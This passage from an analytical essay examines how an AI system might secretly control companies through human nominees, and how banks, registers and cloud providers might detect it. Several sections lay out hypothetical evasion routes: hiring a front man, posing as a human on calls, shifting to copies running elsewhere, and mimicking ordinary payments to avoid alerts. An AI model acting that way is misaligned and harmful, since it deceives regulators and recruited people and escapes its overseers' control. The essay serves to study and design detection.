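For a company like Manfred's, Meow's process would therefore record the name of whoever took the selfie. If an AI had hired Lund, he could open the link on his phone and pass the check. North Korean IT workers already pay Americans for similar help.

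The agent handles most of the other information that reaches the bank, including the business details and the list of owners. Crawford says it also answered the questions about the source of funds, based on what he had told it. This saves an honest customer some typing, but if the AI were the real controller, the bank would be getting its explanation of the money from the party it most needed to question. Under American rules, the person who opens the account is also expected to certify the owners' names to the best of their knowledge. Neither Crawford nor Arvanaghi explains who does this when an agent submits the form.

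Meow's spending controls show more about who is in charge than the ownership form does. By default, an agent can view the account and prepare payments, but a human has to approve each one. As long as Brandt reads what she approves, she controls Quayside's money in the ordinary sense. She can also choose full autonomy, which lets the agent pay without her approval. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026) adds that businesses can raise transfer limits and reduce the number of approvals.

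If Brandt switches the agent to full autonomy, her entry as beneficial owner stays the same, but Meow has a record of the permission she gave and a log of what the agent did with it. Few registers or banks would have comparable records, and Meow has them only because she connected the agent openly. If she gave the agent her own password at an ordinary bank, its logins would look to staff like hers.

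### One owner, many companies

Meow encourages customers to set up more than one company. *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) recommends a separate company for each agent, so that a lawsuit or a malfunction affects only that agent's money. Each company takes about 15 minutes to set up. The customer's parent company owns all of them, so a bank that traced the ownership upwards would find the same human every time.

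Someone with 30 agents could end up as the beneficial owner of 30 companies, all correctly declared. Global Witness treated an owner with more than 100 companies as a warning sign in the British register, but cheap company formation would make that sign less useful because more ordinary businesses would trigger it. The owner's name also would not show which companies the owner was actually running.

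A service called Clawprint goes further in separating the owner from the manager. Labasky's *Clawprint* describes an arrangement in which an AI agent operates a Wyoming LLC and a human "sponsor" legally owns it. The sponsor must be an American citizen or resident with a valid Social Security number, and passes a single identity check. The operating agreement then delegates authority to the agent. Formation costs about $150, and the company gets an EIN and a bank account within three to ten days. ClawHub, which distributes the software, has flagged it as suspicious, so Clawprint's promises need some caution.

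The sponsor's role resembles Lund's, but here the papers state that the agent runs the business, and naming the sponsor as owner would be correct. If he also keeps the profits and can dismiss the agent, he is an owner who delegates a great deal. If he lends his name for a fee and never looks at the account, his role is the same as Lund's. The bank would have the same licence, selfie and ownership form on file in either case.

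## Signs of AI control and proposals for detecting it

If an AI system hired Peter Lund to front for Quayside Imports, the files at the register and the bank would look the same as if Anna Brandt had hired him. Finding the AI would require other evidence, such as where the money goes, whose computers the company uses and what Lund can tell the police. There are no confirmed AI cases to study, so the record on human controllers is the best guide to how well such evidence works. Open Ownership's *Predictions and facts*, an essay from a group that helps governments build ownership registers, mentions no known precedent for an AI owning and controlling a company without human involvement. ClawBank's claims about its agent Manfred don't supply one, since a human was probably named on its forms.

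Almost all of the evidence from human cases applies when a person uses AI as a tool, because that person still wants the money. In all four scenarios in FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 survey of future risks, a criminal or a professional launderer directs the software. The evidence is harder to apply to an AI system that nobody directs, which might be pursuing a goal that someone once gave it in a sentence.

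### Where an AI system would be harder to find

Brandt hides behind Lund so that she can eventually spend the profits, and investigators can ask who paid for each purchase. Some Norwegian owners of Dubai flats stood out because their tax returns showed little wealth. An AI system would have no use for a flat and would instead spend money on computing, software and helpers, which are normal costs for a small technology firm. Paying no dividends would not look odd either, since many young companies reinvest all their profits.

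Knobel argues in ACAMS Today that deterrence depends on people weighing the chance of being caught against the harshness of the penalty, and that neither matters to an AI agent. He is probably right about the agent, but most penalties in this field fall on the people around the controller. Lund can still go to prison, and a Slovak attorney who signs a careless verification can still be fined. The AI controller itself, however, would lack the fear of punishment that gives a human controller a reason to stop. Thousands of Scandinavian tax evaders came forward when the risk of exposure rose, but a system told to "make money" might carry on.

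Knobel also expects AI agents to create hundreds of companies, each with limited liability, so that the victims of one could not recover money from the others. But each company needs a human name on its papers. Using a different front person for each company creates many possible witnesses, while reusing one person creates a pattern that anyone can see in a register searchable by owner, such as Britain's. The United States no longer collects owners' names for its own companies, so an AI agent creating many companies there would be less likely to be detected.

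FATF warns that criminals could train software on records of ordinary payments, such as payrolls, to produce transfers that resemble them. They could also train it on the authorities' published descriptions of laundering methods, so that it avoids the warning signs. FATF gives no case in which this has happened. A careful human like Brandt can already do some of this by hand, and software would mainly make it possible to do it for many accounts at once.

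### Where it would be easier to find

An AI system has to run on a computer. If it runs on a rented server or a developer's own service, it has an account in somebody's name and a regular bill, and a firm can switch it off, which is not possible with a human controller. With an openly available model, the developer may have no part in running it, but the firm renting out the server is still involved. Hardware that the system controls itself would need a human to house it and plug it in, as helpers did with laptops for North Korean IT workers.

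The system also can't walk into a bank branch, but this helps only where the bank requires a visit. FATF describes criminals who combined stolen identity documents with suspects' own details to create "hybrid" identities, which they used to open accounts and get past facial recognition. Another group staged a video conference with fake executives and persuaded a finance chief to transfer $25 million. People ran both schemes, so the cases show what AI tools can do, but not whether an AI could organise such a fraud alone.

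Lund, the recruited human, might still confess. He would probably have more evidence to hand over than if he worked for Brandt, because an AI could instruct him only through messages or calls. But he might not know that his employer was an AI. In one of FATF's scenarios, software recruits and manages hundreds of people who lend their bank accounts. If the AI called itself Anna on the phone, Lund would truthfully describe a woman who does not exist, and the police might spend months looking for her. They could still trace the phone number and the account that paid his fee.

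The best evidence might be in the logs of an AI developer or hosting firm. The operator of an AI service may have the instructions the system received, the actions it took and the text it produced while planning them, whereas a phone company can usually tell the police when two people spoke but not what they said. Police would generally need to suspect a particular company before asking for such records, but a developer that monitored its own service could find a case that nobody had reported. Neither approach helps if the system has moved to a copy running elsewhere, or if the operator deletes its records quickly.

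Most of these advantages for investigators depend on computing firms, while the disclosure rules depend on companies, registers and banks. A bank can see Quayside's payments to a server company but not what the server does.

### Why a good test would still mostly find innocent companies

Signs that a company is automated include answering e-mails within seconds at any hour, having nobody answer the phone, and paying for a lot of computing but no wages. FATF's indicators of AI-enabled fraud include logins from IP addresses that don't fit the customer and one device used by several supposedly separate parties.

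Many honest companies now show the same signs because their owners use AI agents openly, so a test for automation would pick them up too. *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* (Gorelov) describes a customer whose assistant checks her balance every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. Software built to spot abnormal human behaviour can mistake this for something suspicious. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund staff note, says that fraud models based on human habits become ineffective when agents start the transactions.

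False alarms are a much bigger problem if AI-controlled companies are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI secretly controls 100 of 32.6 million companies, about the number that FinCEN once expected to report under the Corporate Transparency Act, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would find 90 AI-controlled companies but also flag about 326,000 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 3,600 would be right. If each alarm took an hour to check, 180 people would need a full year to find the 90.

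| Hypothetical case | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms per company found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 AI-controlled companies, one test | 90 | About 326,000 | About 3,600 |
| 10,000 AI-controlled companies, one test | 9,000 | About 326,000 | About 37 |
| 100 AI-controlled companies, two independent tests | 81 | About 3,260 | About 41 |
| One test on 20,000 companies already under suspicion, 50 of them AI-controlled | 45 | About 200 | About 5 |

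Banks already accept many false alerts. In the 2017 survey of large American banks, only about one alert in 25 led to a suspicious activity report. If there were 100 companies secretly controlled by AI, a test could match that rate only by wrongly flagging no more than about one innocent company in 15,000. If there were none, every alert would be false. Combining two independent tests comes fairly close to the required accuracy, but two tests that both look for automation are not independent, because an honest business run by software would fail both.

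The approach in the last row misses half of the 100 companies, because the other 50 were never under suspicion, but it is the only one that a small investigative team could handle. So it seems better to start from a lead than to scan every company. A lead could be a confession from someone like Lund, a report from a computing firm, or a group of companies with something in common. FATF describes a bank that noticed odd payments by one company and asked for photographs of its premises. Software found that the background of the photographs closely resembled a forged document from an earlier high-risk customer. A system that formed 100 companies from the same templates could repeat a mistake in all of them, so finding one might expose the rest.

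### Following the benefits

Knobel proposes adding benefit to the definition of a beneficial owner, alongside ownership and control. Colombia's definition already covers people with a right to receive dividends. Knobel's would cover any human who benefits in some way, especially financially, from an AI-controlled company. Registers might then have to collect details of assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments, because a passport does not show who receives the money. He also wants the rule to ensure that at least one human is liable for any harm the company causes.

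Brandt may hold no shares and let software make every decision, but if Quayside pays her "consultancy fees" each month, investigators can identify her from the payments. To hide, she would have to route the money through another company or person, which adds cost and gives investigators one more link to find.

The definition would need limits, since a landlord, a lender and Lund himself all benefit from Quayside. Registers would also collect far more private information than they do now, most of it about honest firms and most of it hard to check. The proposal also assumes, as Knobel openly states, that humans will keep using AI to their own advantage and will want the gains, so the test would fail if an AI system reinvested everything.

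FATF has worked on a similar problem in decentralised finance, where automated programs on a blockchain provide financial services and their promoters often say that nobody is in charge. The Tribune's *FATF flags rising misuse of decentralised finance by criminals* summarises FATF's July 2026 report. FATF's rules apply where a person has control or sufficient influence, and the report lists economic benefit as one indicator of this, along with administrative privileges, control over upgrades, and influence over the infrastructure. In the SafeMoon and Forsage frauds, the perpetrators had secretly kept control of key technical functions.

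For an AI-run company, the equivalent questions would be who can change the agent's instructions, who can cancel its server and who can revoke its access to the bank. By asking them, investigators would find an owner who says that the AI is in charge but keeps the passwords, or would at least learn that no human has them. These questions are useful only if somebody asks them, and 132 of the 142 jurisdictions that reported to FATF had not yet applied its standards to decentralised finance. Only two had licensed or registered any such service.

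### A human who turns up in person

Knobel's other remedy is to require at least one identified human in every company, which he also suggests against circular ownership. In ACAMS Today he suggests that countries could require this person to be a resident, have a licensed professional confirm the person's presence, and hold the resident liable if nobody else is behind the company. The founder could prove their identity at a police station or a bank. Countries would stop allowing people to form companies remotely until officials can tell real video from generated video. They would repeat the check whenever a company changes hands, since an AI system could otherwise buy a ready-made company.

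Such a rule would stop an AI that works alone with an invented founder and a forged passport, but not one that hires someone like Lund. Knobel concedes that an AI could remotely engage a nominee to form a company in person, and replies that at least one human would then be involved, "even if only nominally". Knobel's professional would only have to confirm that a human is present, not find out who sent them, which is easier than a Slovak attorney's task of explaining who controls the company.

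Existing companies would also escape the check until they were sold. If a founder passed the check and later handed the business to an AI, she would keep her shares, so nothing would trigger a second check.

Requiring in-person checks would mostly burden honest founders, who can form an Estonian company online in under two hours. EU law also requires member states to offer online formation, at least for private limited companies, so the EU would have to change its directive first. Open Ownership suggests in-person checks through third parties as one option for registries and notes that they cost more than digital ones.

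A single permissive country could weaken the whole arrangement. Open Ownership reports that some American jurisdictions have passed bills to keep AI from becoming a legal person. But Wyoming recognises organisations that may be "algorithmically managed", which might own shares in companies elsewhere. Knobel fears that tax havens will go further and let AI agents form companies in their own right. A registry in another country would then have to decide whether to accept a shareholder with no human behind it.

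### Credentials for agents

Several "know your agent" proposals would check the agent as well as its customer. In Gorelov's version, a bank would identify the agent's maker and owner, confirm that the customer had agreed to what the agent may do, and record its actions for review. Gorelov, a consultant writing an opinion piece, assumes that the agent acts for a customer the bank already knows.

GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind the international system of company identifiers, has a more concrete design, the Agent Mandate Credential, which would let an agent prove cryptographically whom it works for and what authority it has. Suppose Quayside signs a credential that allows its agent to pay tile suppliers up to €20,000 at a time. The agent would show it with each payment order, and the bank could check that the signature is Quayside's and that the amount is within the limit.

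These credentials could expose an agent that has no mandate, exceeds it or pretends to work for another company. They could also help an investigator link a payment to a particular agent. But they don't show who controls the company that signed. If an AI system runs Quayside through Lund, he can sign its mandate, and every credential will be valid. Incode's *What the IMF Got Right About Know Your Agent* similarly objects that these standards verify the agent and its mandate but not the human behind the action. The objection is correct, though Incode has an interest in making it because it sells identity checks.

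An agent that logs in with Brandt's password avoids the credential system. Still, widespread credentials could reduce false alarms, because if most honest agents identified themselves, banks could concentrate on accounts that behave like software but carry no credential. This would work only if honest agents had a reason to register and banks could recognise unregistered ones.

The legal basis is also unsettled. According to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the law treats the agent's acts as those of a legal person. A court might therefore have to decide what Quayside's credential means.

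### Customer checks at cloud providers

Since an AI system needs computers, the firms that rent them out could check their customers as banks do. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, according to Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security says that providers' foreign resellers would also have to run identification programmes, and that the government could restrict malicious users' access.

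Providers would also have to report any deal with a foreigner that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that this duty applies when a provider knows of the deal or is aware of a high probability of it, including when the provider deliberately avoids finding out. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that breaches could bring civil and criminal penalties. The proposal had not become law by March 2025, the date of the copy in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

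The rule would do little to find an AI-run tile importer, because it is aimed at foreign hackers. Its reporting duty covers the training of large models, but an agent that buys tiles only has to run a trained model, which takes far less computing. The identity checks would apply to Brandt in Hamburg but not to an American customer such as Lund, so an AI system could avoid them by renting its server in Lund's name or using a provider the rule doesn't cover.

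Even a wider rule would repeat the passport check that Lund has already passed at the bank. Cloud firms have better evidence than passports, because they can see which accounts run continuously, which share payment cards and which start new copies of the same program. Requiring firms to look at this activity would be more useful against an AI system than requiring them to collect identity documents, although it would mean much closer surveillance of ordinary customers.

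### Would identity checks slow an AI acting without permission?

If an AI system started forming companies and moving money without permission from its developer or user, identity checks would arguably slow it seriously, because banks, registries and payroll firms all ask for a human at some point. The system would need a real person for each account, or a forgery good enough to pass. It would have to find that person, win their trust and pay them, possibly before it had any money. Each recruit might tell someone or keep the money. Even North Korea's IT workers, who have a state behind them, depend on American helpers whom the police can reach.

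Sceptics can answer that people like Lund are easy to find, as the British and Indian counts of money mules suggest, and that software can write the job advertisements that recruit them. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that participants at an October 2026 meeting of public authorities, banks and campaigners concluded that AI is defeating the identity checks used when customers open accounts. An AI system that keeps its money in cryptocurrency may not need an account, since decentralised services let people trade without giving a name.

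The mule figures partly support both sides. They show that many people are willing or gullible enough to act as mules, but every account counted was also detected. An AI system that sold tiles, however, would have no fraud victims to report it. Cryptocurrency also has limits, because a system that wants to rent a warehouse or pay a Portuguese factory will usually need a bank account, or a human who has one.

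Bank and registry checks would probably delay an AI's first account by days or weeks at most, judging by how readily criminals recruit people. They would do more to limit its growth, because an AI can copy its own software in minutes but has to recruit each new helper separately, and using the same few people repeatedly makes the companies easier to link. These judgements are based on human cases. There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI system tried to get past a bank's or registry's full checks by recruiting people. An unsupervised AI might be much worse than a human gang at keeping helpers loyal, or much more patient.

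### Who has taken up the question

By late 2026 several official bodies were working on AI agents in finance, but mostly on agents that act for a known customer or a known criminal. FATF held a roundtable on AI in June 2025 and published its survey of risks later that year. The survey mentions AI agents that could run laundering operations with minimal human oversight, and AI-generated networks of shell companies, but it does not address who the beneficial owner is when no human is in control. After the October 2026 plenary, FATF's president spoke of AI as a means of impersonating people, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. He named fraud, a risk-based approach and information sharing as priorities.

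In November 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, issued 12 suggested "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI themselves (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*). An individual named Stephen T had complained to the board that its discussion treated AI agents mainly as tools that an institution deploys. He pointed out that banks will also deal with outside agents, and asked how a bank should trace one to an accountable party.

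The IMF staff note by Davidovic and Tourpe comes closer to this question. It says regulators need to "consider the implications" of moving from know-your-customer to know-your-agent rules, with verifiable identities for financial bots linked to legal entities. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* overstates this as a call for regulators to make the change. The note gives Davidovic and Tourpe's views, not necessarily the IMF's. Its proposal would also trace a bot only as far as a legal entity, which would leave Quayside's controller still to be found.

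The pilot that Delaware's secretary of state is helping to propose covers only companies that declare their AI manager. Neither Delaware nor FATF appears to have proposed a way to find undeclared AI managers.
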